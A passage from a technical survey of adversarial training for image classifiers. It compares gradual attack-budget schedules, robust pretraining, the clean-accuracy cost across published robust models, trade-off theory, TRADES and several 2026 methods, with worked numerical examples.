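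The gains are unlikely to come from masked gradients, at least for Swin. AutoAttack lowered Swin's robust accuracy at ε = 4 only slightly, from 32.0% to 31.4% on Aircraft and from 43.2% to 42.0% on Cars. Ngnawé and colleagues did not run AutoAttack on the other five models.

### Expected robustness

When one model has better clean accuracy and another has better robust accuracy, it is hard to say which is better overall. Ngnawé and colleagues propose averaging the accuracy over every budget from zero to the target:

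expected robustness = (1/ε_goal) · ∫ Acc(ε) dε, from ε = 0 to ε = ε_goal

They estimate the integral by measuring accuracy at each whole-number budget and joining the points with straight lines. Suppose model A has accuracies of 80%, 70%, 58%, 46% and 36% at budgets of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The two end values count half, so its expected robustness is

(40 + 70 + 58 + 46 + 18) / 4 = 58%

Model B has 60%, 55%, 50%, 45% and 40%, which average 50%. Model A's average is eight points higher, even though it is four points worse at the full budget.

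The schedule improved expected robustness in all 30 combinations at both budgets. This result is weaker than it sounds, because raising clean accuracy also raises expected robustness. At ε = 4, the reported values are all within three points of the plain average of clean and robust accuracy, so a model can lose a point of robust accuracy and still score higher if it gains clearly more than a point of clean accuracy. For ViT on Dogs, expected robustness rose from 36.93% to 41.62% while robust accuracy fell by 4.28 points.

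Ngnawé and colleagues defend the average as more realistic, since an attacker may or may not have altered a given picture. But an attacker who can change each pixel value by 4 has little reason to choose a budget at random, unless smaller changes are harder to detect. It may be more natural to consider what share of pictures are attacked at the full budget. The schedule gives more correct answers overall when that share is below 77% for ViT on Dogs and below 64% for ConvNeXt on Dogs. In both cases, the schedule suits a developer who expects mostly ordinary pictures, but not one who needs a guarantee against a determined attacker.

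In the 21 combinations where both accuracies rose, the same method wins whichever measure is used. The case for the schedule on Aircraft and Cars does not depend on the average.

Training directly for the average worked less well. When Ngnawé and colleagues drew a new random budget between 0 and 4 for each epoch, Swin's expected robustness on Cars was 54.68%, compared with 66.41% for the schedule. Random draws introduce large budgets early in training, when they do the most harm.

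### How gradual does the increase need to be?

Ngnawé and colleagues varied both epochs of the schedule for Swin on Cars. The table shows some of their results at ε = 4.

| Attacks begin (T₁) | Full budget from (T₂) | Clean | Robust | Expected robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60.2% | 31.9% | 45.9% |
| 0 | 30 | 78.4% | 44.7% | 63.4% |
| 5 | 5 | 64.2% | 29.5% | 47.3% |
| 5 | 25 | 81.1% | 48.6% | 66.6% |
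| 12 | 12 | 1.9% | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| 12 | 30 | 83.0% | 47.3% | 67.1% |
| 12 | 37 | 84.7% | 43.2% | 66.4% |
| 12 | 50 | 84.8% | 35.8% | 63.3% |
| 25 | 50 | 84.3% | 24.8% | 57.5% |

After an abrupt switch following 12 clean epochs, the model's clean accuracy fell to 1.9% and never recovered. Switching after five epochs had little effect, good or bad. On CIFAR-10, networks had come through abrupt switches much later in training. The collapse cannot be explained by too little remaining training, since more than half of the summed learning rate was still to come. The rate may instead have been too high: it was still close to its peak at epoch 12, so the first full-strength attacks could have pushed the parameters far from a good solution. Jeddi and colleagues did the opposite, using the full attack budget at once but a low learning rate. Ngnawé and colleagues changed only the two epochs, so their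 experiment can't show whether starting with a low learning rate would also have prevented the collapse.

Even without clean epochs, a ramp over 30 epochs raised both clean and robust accuracy by more than 12 points. Reaching the full budget later improved clean accuracy but, past a certain point, reduced robustness. Starting the ramp at epoch 5 and reaching the full budget at epoch 25 gave 5.4 points more robust accuracy and 3.6 points less clean accuracy than the standard setting, which starts at epoch 12 and reaches the full budget at epoch 37.

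They also tried starting the ramp automatically when accuracy on held-out pictures levelled off, much as in Gupta and colleagues' rule, and continuing it to the last epoch. This rescued the same models as the fixed schedule but left them less robust. ConvNeXt on Cars had 50.3% robust accuracy, compared with 57.7% under the fixed schedule.

### Ramps for residual networks and transformers

Raising the attack strength gradually had given mixed results in training from scratch. Pang, Yang and colleagues saw almost no effect on a ResNet-18. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022) found a large effect on XCiT-N12, a small transformer they trained on a hundred-class subset of ImageNet with a target of ε = 4. The model learned poorly in its first few epochs when they attacked it at full strength.

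| Length of ramp | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.46% | 30.48% |
| 5 epochs | 52.04% | 32.86% |
| 10 epochs | 54.62% | 33.84% |
| 20 epochs | 56.10% | 34.88% |
| 30 epochs | 56.12% | 34.54% |

They suggested that a ramp helps transformers because these models, unlike ResNets, have few built-in assumptions about how images are organised and must learn more from the data. But the benefit nearly vanished when they trained a larger transformer of the same family on all of ImageNet, where a ten-epoch ramp added 0.30 points of clean accuracy and 0.66 of robust accuracy. Lighter data augmentation added 9.42 points of robust accuracy. A ConvNeXt that they trained with heavy augmentation failed with or without a ramp.

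Ngnawé and colleagues present their gains on ResNet-50 as a contrast with the earlier results for residual networks. At ε = 4, the schedule raised that network's robust accuracy from 2.9% to 11.1% on Aircraft and from 2.9% to 19.3% on Cars. Of the three tasks that ResNet-50 could learn at full strength, the schedule left robust accuracy almost unchanged on one and lowered it by four to five points on the other two. Whether full-strength training gets stuck seems to predict the effect of a ramp better than the type of network does. ResNets rarely get stuck on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, which would explain why Pang, Yang and colleagues saw no benefit.

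A test on Imagenette, a small set of easily distinguished ImageNet classes, supports the same conclusion. Swin and ConvNeXt trained on it without difficulty at full attack strength, and at ε = 4 the schedule changed their robust accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

### Is robust pretraining indispensable?

Developers can also start with a model already adversarially trained on ImageNet. In *TWINS*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) called such robust pretraining "indispensable to downstream robustness". Ngnawé and colleagues set out to challenge that view, but their results support a compromise. The table gives clean and robust accuracy for ConvNeXt at ε = 4.

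| Starting model and fine-tuning | Aircraft | Caltech | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, full strength | 7.6% / 4.5% | 83.3% / 61.5% | 69.6% / 43.2% |
| Clean, schedule | 78.4% / 38.0% | 89.4% / 61.5% | 88.9% / 57.7% |
| Robust, full strength | 78.3% / 62.0% | 85.2% / 67.1% | 86.1% / 68.4% |

With the schedule, a clean-trained ConvNeXt matched or exceeded the clean accuracy of the robust one. Its robust accuracy was still 6 to 24 points lower, even though its original training had used a larger image dataset. The schedule is less useful for a model that is already robust. On Aircraft, it raised the robust ConvNeXt's clean accuracy by 1.9 points but lowered its robust accuracy by 12.3 points.

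Liu, Xu and colleagues' comparison shows that clean pretraining helps too. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 for 60 epochs at ε = 8, with the attack at full strength throughout. The last two rows are Ngnawé and colleagues' results for the same design and budget. Each cell again gives clean and robust accuracy.

| Starting model and fine-tuning | Caltech | CUB | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random (Liu, Xu and colleagues) | 49.0% / 31.8% | 12.4% / 3.7% | 7.3% / 3.6% |
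| Clean (Liu, Xu and colleagues) | 64.7% / 39.9% | 53.3% / 19.7% | 42.0% / 13.3% |
| Robust (Liu, Xu and colleagues) | 75.9% / 48.4% | 65.7% / 26.6% | 60.1% / 19.8% |
| Clean, full strength (Ngnawé and colleagues) | 53.6% / 26.8% | 30.9% / 8.3% | 27.1% / 7.0% |
| Clean, schedule (Ngnawé and colleagues) | 67.6% / 23.0% | 59.5% / 8.7% | 50.9% / 6.9% |

This comparison raises a doubt about the 2026 study by Ngnawé and colleagues. Liu, Xu and colleagues started from a clean model, used no schedule, and got about twice the robust accuracy that Ngnawé and colleagues got with one. The experiments used different data splits and optimisers, and the 2026 study tested with ten-step Auto-PGD, which is somewhat stronger than the earlier study's ten-step PGD. Those differences in testing seem too small to explain the whole gap. Ngnawé and colleagues also chose the learning rate by clean accuracy, with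 a search of only 30 minutes per model and task. They ran that search for full-strength training and reused the results for the schedule, so the tuning did not favour the schedule. Even so, better settings might have prevented some of the failures that the schedule repaired. Running the schedule with Liu, Xu and colleagues' settings would show how much of its advantage remains.

The need for a robust starting model also depends on how much of the network the developer retrains. In *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, Hua, Gu and colleagues (2024) compared full fine-tuning with methods that update only a small part of the network or add small trainable modules. From clean weights, full fine-tuning was the most robust. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, a fully fine-tuned ViT reached 50.45% robust accuracy from clean weights and 51.62% from robust ones, according to the paper's supplement.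 The gap was wider on Caltech, with 25.91% from clean weights and 36.68% from robust ones.

Methods that train fewer parameters did much worse when they started from a clean model. With LoRA, which freezes the network and trains small additions to some of its layers, a clean-trained Swin reached 0.28% robust accuracy on Caltech, while a robustly trained one reached 50.25%. Retraining only the last layer leaves the features as easy to disturb as before, and Hua and colleagues found that it gave less than 5% robust accuracy on either dataset. For these methods, robust pretraining is close to "indispensable" at full attack strength. Ngnawé and colleagues retrained every parameter and left using their schedule with LoRA to future work.

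Hua and colleagues also found that clean pretraining on more data was no substitute for robust pretraining. Their fully fine-tuned CLIP ViT reached only 5.29% robust accuracy on Caltech at ε = 8. Ngnawé and colleagues' CLIP ViT reached a similar 7.29% when trained at full attack strength from the start, but 33.70% when the strength was raised gradually. That is close to the 36.68% that Hua and colleagues got from a robust ViT. Much of CLIP's apparent weakness as a starting point therefore came from using full-strength attacks too early.

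Other work from 2026 fine-tunes CLIP to resist attacks on many tasks without retraining it for each. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) uses a budget of only ε = 1 and reports an average robust accuracy of 38.39%. *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* (2026) includes models trained with the established method, TeCoA, and tested at ε = 4 and ε = 8. Their accuracy under attack fell steadily as the budget grew. Raising the attack strength gradually might help at those larger budgets, since it made the most difference to CLIP models in Ngnawé and colleagues' experiments.

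## The cost in clean accuracy across 186 robust models

Individual experiments have found very different losses in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Agarwal and colleagues' networks lost about six points after delayed BIM training, and Mądry and colleagues' smaller network lost 13. *VanillaBench*, from July 2026, estimates the loss for 186 published robust models by comparing each with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design. On average, the robust models were 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-100 figure is probably too high, because the study seems to have used some CIFAR-10 accuracies as references for CIFAR-100.

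### Matching robust models with ordinary ones

The robust models come from RobustBench, a public ranking that tests published models with AutoAttack. For each one, *VanillaBench* subtracts an ordinary model's accuracy from the robust model's clean accuracy.

The gap in clean accuracy depends on which ordinary model the robust models are compared with. Against the best ordinary model for each dataset, the mean gap is 12.0 points on CIFAR-10, 29.5 on CIFAR-100 and 17.9 on ImageNet. But those ordinary models often have newer designs or more training data, so part of the gap isn't due to adversarial training. Comparing networks of the same design removes much of this difference.

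The study found a published ordinary accuracy for the same design for 90 models. For another 94, it used the nearest design with a known accuracy, such as WideResNet-40-8 in place of the larger WideResNet-70-16. The remaining two models had no match.

| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean gap, all matches | Mean gap, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
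| CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 | 7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 budget of 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 | 4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ε = 8 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 | 14.0 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, ε = 4 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 | 8.5 (30 models) |

Restricting the comparison to exact matches changes little except on CIFAR-100, where the gap shrinks by 3.5 points. One reason is that the study appears to have compared a CIFAR-100 model with a CIFAR-10 reference. It places a WideResNet-70-16 with 75.13% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 20.21 points below its reference, which puts the reference at 95.34%. The study gives that same figure for WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10, while an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100.

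RobustBench lists six networks of this design for CIFAR-100, and three ensembles that contain one. Using 80.75% as the reference accuracy for the six networks lowers the mean gap from 17.5 points to about 15.2. If the study treated the ensembles the same way, correcting their reference accuracy too lowers the mean gap to about 14.0 points, the same as for the exact matches.

Several of the 30 ImageNet models are not exact matches, because they have modified first layers and the study compares them with the standard version. Some of the study's captions are also inconsistent with its tables. One caption gives the ImageNet models' clean accuracies as 50% to 84%, the range quoted earlier, but the tables imply 53% to 81%.

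### What the averages leave out

The ordinary networks in these comparisons come from many sources, and some could have been more accurate, which would widen the gaps. The study's reference for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 is 93.02%, while Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained one to 95.09%. For ImageNet, the study deliberately used accuracies from an older training recipe where a newer one was available.

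Unequal training data also makes the cost look smaller. Many of the robust models had millions of extra training images, often made by a generative model, while the ordinary CIFAR networks used as exact matches had only the standard training set.

Some of the models in the average are not robust. The CIFAR-10 list on RobustBench includes four defences with robust accuracies below 1.5%. The smallest gap among the exact matches, 2.18 points, fits a ResNet-18 with 90.84% clean accuracy and 1.35% robust accuracy.

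Hou and Liu avoided these problems with a controlled experiment. They trained the same network on the same schedule at five perturbation budgets, including zero, which is ordinary training. The table gives their results for ResNet-18, with robust accuracy measured under 20-step PGD at ε = 8.

| Training budget | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
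| 0 | 95.09% | 0.00% | 75.42% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 93.09% | 20.50% | 69.83% | 5.05% |
| 2 | 91.11% | 28.68% | 66.11% | 10.76% |
| 4 | 88.51% | 36.57% | 61.08% | 15.93% |
| 8 | 84.07% | 43.10% | 55.62% | 20.10% |

Training at ε = 8 lowered clean accuracy by 11.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 19.8 on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell most over the first unit of ε, by 5.6 points, and by about 1.4 points for each of the last four units. A WideResNet-28-10 lost slightly less, 9.0 and 18.1 points, in line with the earlier finding that wider networks lose less. But on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes, it lost more than the ResNet-18, 10.0 points compared with 8.9.

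All these losses on CIFAR are larger than the averages over published models, as we would expect if extra data and better training recipes have reduced the loss in clean accuracy since the basic method appeared.

### The current leaders

As of April 2026, the CIFAR rankings on RobustBench had no entries from after 2024. The table shows the leading single network for each dataset and two notable rivals. Each model's robust accuracy is the lowest anyone has measured for it, which may be below the AutoAttack figure.

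| Dataset | Model | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-94-16, with 300 million generated images | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | MeanSparse, built on the model above | 93.60% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10 | MixedNUTS, two networks combined | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-70-16, with 50 million generated images | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100 | MeanSparse, built on the model above | 75.13% | 42.25% |
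| CIFAR-100 | MixedNUTS, two networks combined | 83.08% | 41.80% |

*VanillaBench* names MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model because it scores 75.28% under AutoAttack. MeanSparse adds an operation to a robust network that has already been trained. When an attacker replaces that operation with a smoother approximation to compute the gradients, accuracy falls to 73.10%, below that of the original network. The same happens on CIFAR-100. RobustBench publishes the lowest known accuracy beside the AutoAttack accuracy because a defence can end up fitted to the standard test.

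MeanSparse also leads on ImageNet according to *VanillaBench*, with a Swin-L that reaches 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy. Both figures come from rankings based on AutoAttack, so the robust accuracy may be a point or two too high if the weakness found on CIFAR also applies to ImageNet.

On CIFAR-10, the leading network is 2.3 points less accurate than the study's reference for an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, and 1.1 points less accurate than the one RobustBench lists, which scores 94.78%. The loss is small, but the leading network is much larger and was trained with 300 million additional images.

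MixedNUTS reduces the loss of clean accuracy in a different way, by combining the outputs of an accurate ordinary classifier and a robust one. On CIFAR-100, its clean accuracy is 7.9 points higher than the leading robust model's, and its robust accuracy is only 0.9 points lower. It requires running both networks on every picture.

### ResNet, ViT, ConvNeXt and Swin at one budget

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) compares robust classifiers with human judgements and lists the models' accuracies. Four of the models were trained on ImageNet with three-step PGD at ε = 4. The robust accuracies were measured with AutoAttack at the same budget, on a sample of 1,000 images.

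| Network | Parameters | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 45 million | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B | 87 million | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 198 million | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 197 million | 79.7% | 62.3% |

The ranking follows size almost perfectly, so it says little about design. The ResNet also had a shorter training schedule with less data augmentation.

Among the 17 other models that Reznik and colleagues list, a ViT-B and a ConvNeXt-B from Singh and colleagues' ImageNet work allow a fairer comparison. Both have convolutional stems and just under 90 million parameters. The ViT-B reached 76.8% clean and 56.0% robust accuracy, and the ConvNeXt-B reached 77.1% and 58.5%. With 1,000 images, each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so it is hard to tell which design is more accurate.

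The training recipe made a much larger difference. Three robust versions of Swin-B, all with 88 million parameters, scored 38.8%, 53.1% and 57.7% under AutoAttack. The least robust version also had the lowest clean accuracy, at 75.3%, so the better recipes improved both.

These results don't show which design loses the most clean accuracy when trained for robustness. To find out, one would need to train each of the four with and without attacks, using the same data and schedule.

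### A data set on which the cost is unavoidable

The cost has fallen over the years, which raises the question of whether it could fall to zero. In 2019, Tsipras and colleagues constructed a simple data set on which it cannot. Each example has a label y, equally likely to be +1 or −1, and two kinds of feature:

x₁ = y with probability p, and −y otherwise

x₂, …, x_{d+1} = independent normal variables with mean ηy and standard deviation 1

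The first feature is reliable but sometimes wrong. Each of the other d features is nearly useless alone, but together they can be very informative. With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign about 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time.

An attacker who can change each feature by ε = 2η = 0.06 can move the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy. A classifier that averages the weak features is 99.9% accurate on clean examples, but this attack makes it wrong 99.9% of the time. The reliable feature is +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot flip its sign, and a classifier that uses only this feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

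The theorem covers every possible classifier, including those that combine the two kinds of feature. If clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then robust accuracy is at most

pδ / (1 − p)

for any budget of 2η or more, provided p is at least one half.

The proof relies on some attacked examples being indistinguishable from some clean ones. In an attacked example whose reliable feature points to the true class, the weak features point to the other class. A clean example whose reliable feature is wrong and whose weak features are right has the same kind of conflict, with the same distribution of values, so the classifier has to treat both alike.

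Let s be the share of conflicting examples on which the classifier follows the reliable feature. Let t be the share of examples without a conflict on which it goes against both kinds of feature. Then

clean error = (1 − p)s + pt ≤ δ

accuracy under this attack = ps + (1 − p)t

Multiplying the first line by p/(1 − p) gives ps + p²t/(1 − p) ≤ pδ/(1 − p). Since p is at least one half, p²/(1 − p) is at least 1 − p, so the accuracy under attack cannot exceed pδ/(1 − p). A stronger attack could only lower that accuracy.

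With p = 0.95 and δ = 1%, the limit is 19%. Out of 1,000 clean examples, the reliable feature is wrong in 50, and the classifier can make at most ten mistakes. It is most accurate under attack if all ten are among those 50, which means it follows the reliable feature in a fifth of conflicts. Under attack, 950 of the examples have a conflict where the reliable feature is right, and the classifier gets a fifth of them, or 190, correct.

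The limit rises quickly as clean accuracy falls. It is 38% at δ = 2% and reaches 100% at about 5.3%. Full use of the reliable feature therefore lowers clean accuracy by only about five points here. The construction proves that some loss of clean accuracy can be unavoidable even with unlimited data and computing power, but the size of the loss depends on how good the robust features are, and nobody knows the equivalent of p for photographs.

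### Are real classes far enough apart?

Yang and colleagues replied that the classes in real image collections do not overlap in this way. They found that the distance between images of different classes was three to seven times the usual attack budget on MNIST, CIFAR-10, the house-number collection SVHN and a restricted version of ImageNet, according to *Adversarial Fine-tune with Dynamically Regulated Adversary* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2022).

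If images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier exists that is both accurate and robust to changes of up to r. One such classifier gives each input the label of the nearest known image. If an attacker changes an image by ε, which is less than r, the result is within ε of the original. Every image of another class is at least 2r − ε away, which is more than r, so the nearest image still has the correct label.

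This rule requires the correct label of the original picture, or of one very close to it. A developer has labels only for the training set, and a new photograph of a dog is not usually within a few units per pixel of any training photograph. The existence proof doesn't show how to label new pictures, which fall between the known ones. Robustness can be much lower on new pictures, as it was for Mądry and colleagues' wide network, which resisted PGD on every training picture but on fewer than half of the test pictures.

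Measuring distances in a finite collection also cannot rule out the kind of conflict between accuracy and robustness in Tsipras and colleagues' example. Their data has 10,000 weak features that each vary by about 1, so two examples of opposite classes will almost certainly differ in some feature by far more than the attack budget of 0.06. Any sample of realistic size would therefore pass the separation test, yet no classifier can be both 99% accurate and more than 19% robust on new examples. Separation is good evidence that attacks do not turn one known image into another, but weaker evidence that there is a robust classifier that loses little clean accuracy.

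Hou and colleagues accept the reply and suggest that the networks are too small to learn ordinary and robust patterns together. They point out that robust training barely lowers clean accuracy on MNIST but lowers it by about ten points on CIFAR-10. Network size explains part of the loss, but Mądry and colleagues' wide network was large enough to fit its attacked training pictures and still lost 7.9 points.

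### The argument from limited data

A third explanation is that current networks can represent robust classifiers, but finding them takes more data. Schmidt and colleagues argued this in 2018 using a model that *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) restates. The model has two classes, whose average images are θ and −θ. An example with label y is yθ plus random noise of standard deviation σ in each of its d values.

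Suppose every entry of θ is +1 or −1, d is a million and σ is 10. The developer multiplies each training example by its label and averages the results to get an estimate w. The predicted class of a new picture x is the sign of its score, w · x.

One training example is enough to classify clean pictures. For a picture of class +1, the score averages a million and varies by about 100,000, so it is practically never negative. But w is mostly noise, and its entries average about 8 in absolute value. An attacker who changes every value by 0.5 in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 0.5 × 8 × 1,000,000, or 4 million, which flips the prediction.

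Averaging n training examples divides the noise in w by √n. With 25 examples, the average absolute value of an entry falls to about 1.8, and the same attack lowers the score by 0.9 million, which leaves it positive. The noise helps the attacker because the attack exploits every wrong weight at once, while in a clean picture the effects of the wrong weights mostly cancel.

The number of examples needed for robustness grows with σ². One example is enough for clean classification as long as σ² is at most a small multiple of √d. At that limit, robust classification needs a number of examples that grows with √d, while clean classification still needs only one. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can do much better. Wang and colleagues proved that, in the same model, a number of unlabelled examples proportional to √d can close the gap.

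Results on CIFAR-100 fit this explanation fairly well. RobustBench lists a WideResNet-28-10 trained with 1 million generated images at 62.41% clean and 32.06% robust accuracy, and another trained with 50 million at 72.58% clean and 38.77% robust. The clean accuracy gap to an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 is 18.3 points for the first and 8.2 for the second, although the two robust models also differ in training method and in the quality of the generated images.

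More data should remove all of the loss in clean accuracy if Schmidt and colleagues' model captures the whole problem, but only part of it if real images resemble Tsipras and colleagues' data set. We can't tell from the published robust models which is the case, because robust CIFAR-100 networks are still less accurate than ordinary ones even with the largest generated training sets, and the generated images are imperfect.

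### TRADES: setting a price for robustness

While the theory remains open, developers can at least choose how much clean accuracy to give up. TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, does this with a weight in the loss. It starts from an identity:

robust error = clean error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of images that the network classifies correctly when they are clean but misclassifies under attack. For example, one of the TRADES networks in *ExGrad* had 84.21% clean accuracy and 49.53% accuracy under AutoAttack. Its robust error of 50.5% is the sum of a 15.8% clean error and a 34.7% boundary error.

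TRADES gives each part its own term:

Loss = L(f(x), y) + β · max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ), f(x))

The first term compares the prediction for the clean picture, f(x), with the correct label. The second term doesn't use the label. It compares the predictions for the clean and attacked pictures, and the attack searches for the change that makes these two predictions differ most. A larger β makes the network more consistent under attack but usually lowers clean accuracy.

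Suppose there are two classes and the network gives the correct one a probability of 0.7 on the clean picture and 0.4 on the attacked one. The first term is −log 0.7, or 0.36. TRADES measures the second with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

0.7 · log(0.7/0.4) + 0.3 · log(0.3/0.6) = 0.18

With β = 6, the total loss is 0.36 + 1.10 = 1.46, and the disagreement term makes up three quarters of it, compared with a third if β were 1.

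*ExGrad* includes a comparison of three values of β with PGD training on CIFAR-10, using a WideResNet-28-4.

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.00% | 49.12% |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 84.94% | 47.51% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.21% | 49.53% |
| TRADES, β = 9 | 82.40% | 49.88% |

TRADES with β = 6 did slightly better than PGD training on both measures, but this advantage is not consistent. On Wang and colleagues' ResNet-18, TRADES gained 0.9 points under AutoAttack but lost 3.3 points of clean accuracy. Hou and Liu tried two TRADES settings on the same design. One was worse than PGD training on both measures, and the other raised clean accuracy from 84.07% to 91.49% but left only 3.31% robust accuracy at ε = 8. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a later finding that TRADES can mask gradients with some settings, which makes results from PGD tests alone less trustworthy.

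### What the methods of 2026 gain

Three methods from 2026 try to improve clean and robust accuracy at once. The table compares each with the PGD training results from the same paper. Robust accuracy is measured against AutoAttack, except in the last row, which uses 20-step PGD.

| Method | Dataset and network | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Alignment | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.92% → 83.69% | 46.74% → 47.94% |
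| Robust Alignment | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 87.49% → 87.54% | 50.96% → 51.76% |
| Robust Alignment | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56.56% → 58.53% | 25.02% → 25.65% |
| ExGrad | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-4 | 83.00% → 83.75% | 49.12% → 51.25% |
| ExGrad | CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-4 | 53.69% → 57.80% | 24.42% → 27.53% |
| ExGrad | ImageNet-100, WideResNet-28-4 | 75.86% → 73.53% | 44.81% → 45.36% |
| Range of budgets | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 84.07% → 87.44% | 43.10% → 45.16% |

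Robust Alignment is based on an experiment with pictures that the network only barely classifies correctly, which Wang and colleagues defined as those an attack can get misclassified with a tenth of the usual budget. Weakening the training attacks on these pictures hardly changed the network's robustness and could improve its clean accuracy, but weakening them on the other pictures did serious damage.

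Their method therefore reduces the budget for the borderline pictures. It also makes two randomly altered copies of each picture, such as different crops, attacks both, and blends the results. The network's prediction for the blended picture has to match the same blend of its predictions for the two copies before the attack. This is meant to make the network's output change smoothly between pictures.

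The gains are small. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 improved on Cons-AT, an earlier method that also compares two altered copies of each image, by 0.27 points in clean accuracy and 0.22 points under AutoAttack, about as much as results varied between runs. The WideResNet-28-10's clean accuracy is still 8.5 points below the 96.0% of its ordinarily trained counterpart.

*ExGrad* changes how the network combines its updates. For each batch, it computes one gradient from clean pictures, one from attacked pictures and one from attacked pictures after a small, harmful change to the parameters. The last comes from an earlier method called adversarial weight perturbation, or AWP. ExGrad takes a small trial step along each gradient, measures how much the step helps on the attacked pictures, and undoes it. It then looks for the best combination

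β₁ · g_clean + β₂ · g_attacked + β₃ · g_AWP

in which the three weights add up to 1 and the square root of the sum of their squares is at most R.

The weight on the clean gradient soon became negative in almost every batch. The other two gradients also point partly in the clean direction, so a negative weight doesn't mean that the network was unlearning clean pictures. With R = 0.8, the setting in the table, the combined update still had a clearly positive clean component throughout the last 50 epochs.

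On CIFAR-100, ExGrad beat AWP by 3.8 points in clean accuracy and 1.8 points under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, most of the AutoAttack gain over PGD training came from AWP, and ExGrad added only 0.2 points. Raising R to 1.2 on CIFAR-10 increased accuracy under 20-step PGD from 56.5% to 59.2% but lowered it under AutoAttack from 51.3% to 50.0%, so the stronger setting seems to fit the network to PGD. Selecting which saved network to report by its PGD accuracy on the test images probably inflates every method's results a little. An ExGrad epoch takes 1.7 times as long as an epoch of PGD training.

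Hou and Liu train one network for a range of budgets by giving it the budget as an additional input. A small added network turns this number into a scale and a shift for each channel of the features:

(1 + Γ(ε)) · F(x) + B(ε)

During training, each budget is 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8, with zero chosen more often than the rest. The additions increase the number of parameters by 4.6%.

Their headline result for CIFAR-10 is 93.85% clean accuracy, close to ordinary training, together with 45.16% robust accuracy at ε = 8. To get both scores, the tester gives the network the attack budget as an input, set to 0 for clean pictures and 8 for attacked ones. A real attacker would not disclose the budget. With the input fixed at 0, accuracy on pictures attacked at ε = 8 drops to 11.68%. With the input fixed at 8, clean accuracy is 87.44%, the figure in the table.

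That is still 3.4 points better than PGD training, with 2.1 points more robust accuracy. But the PGD baseline was weak. Wang and colleagues' PGD-trained ResNet-18 had 50.34% accuracy under a 100-step attack, seven points more than Hou and Liu's had under only 20 steps. Robust overfitting could explain the difference, since Hou and Liu trained for 200 epochs with two sharp cuts in the learning rate. Varying the budget may have worked partly by reducing this overfitting.

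The method also did worse than ordinary PGD training in one of its own tests. On Tiny-ImageNet, a WideResNet-28-10 given the correct budget reached 21.82% at ε = 8, while PGD training at that budget reached 39.61%.

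## Stored attack examples and freshly generated ones

Most of the robust accuracies so far were measured with fresh attacks, which the tester computes against the finished network. A network can correctly classify nearly all the adversarial examples from its training and still fail when it is attacked again with the same method. This tends to happen when the developer makes the examples once, stores them and retrains on them. Making new ones at every update greatly reduces the problem. Developers have also used examples made against other networks, which takes less computation but protects less well.

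### Why stored examples go out of date

The result of an attack depends on the network's parameters as well as the picture. Suppose A(x, θ) is the adversarial example that an attack such as BIM makes from a picture x against parameters θ. If the developer stores A(x, θ_old) and retrains the network on it, the parameters become θ_new and the network learns to classify A(x, θ_old) correctly. An attacker who runs BIM again gets A(x, θ_new), which was not in the training set.

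A classifier with two features can show this. Let (4, 1) be a picture of the positive class and (−4, −1) one of the negative class. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results, and outputs "positive" if the total is above zero. The attacker may change each feature by up to 3.

| Weights | Score of (4, 1) | Score of stored example (1, 4) | Fresh attack on (4, 1) | Its score |
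|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: (1, −1) | 3 | −3 | (1, 4) | −3 |
| Retrained once: (1, 1) | 5 | 5 | (1, −2) | −1 |
| Retrained twice: (1, 0) | 4 | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 |

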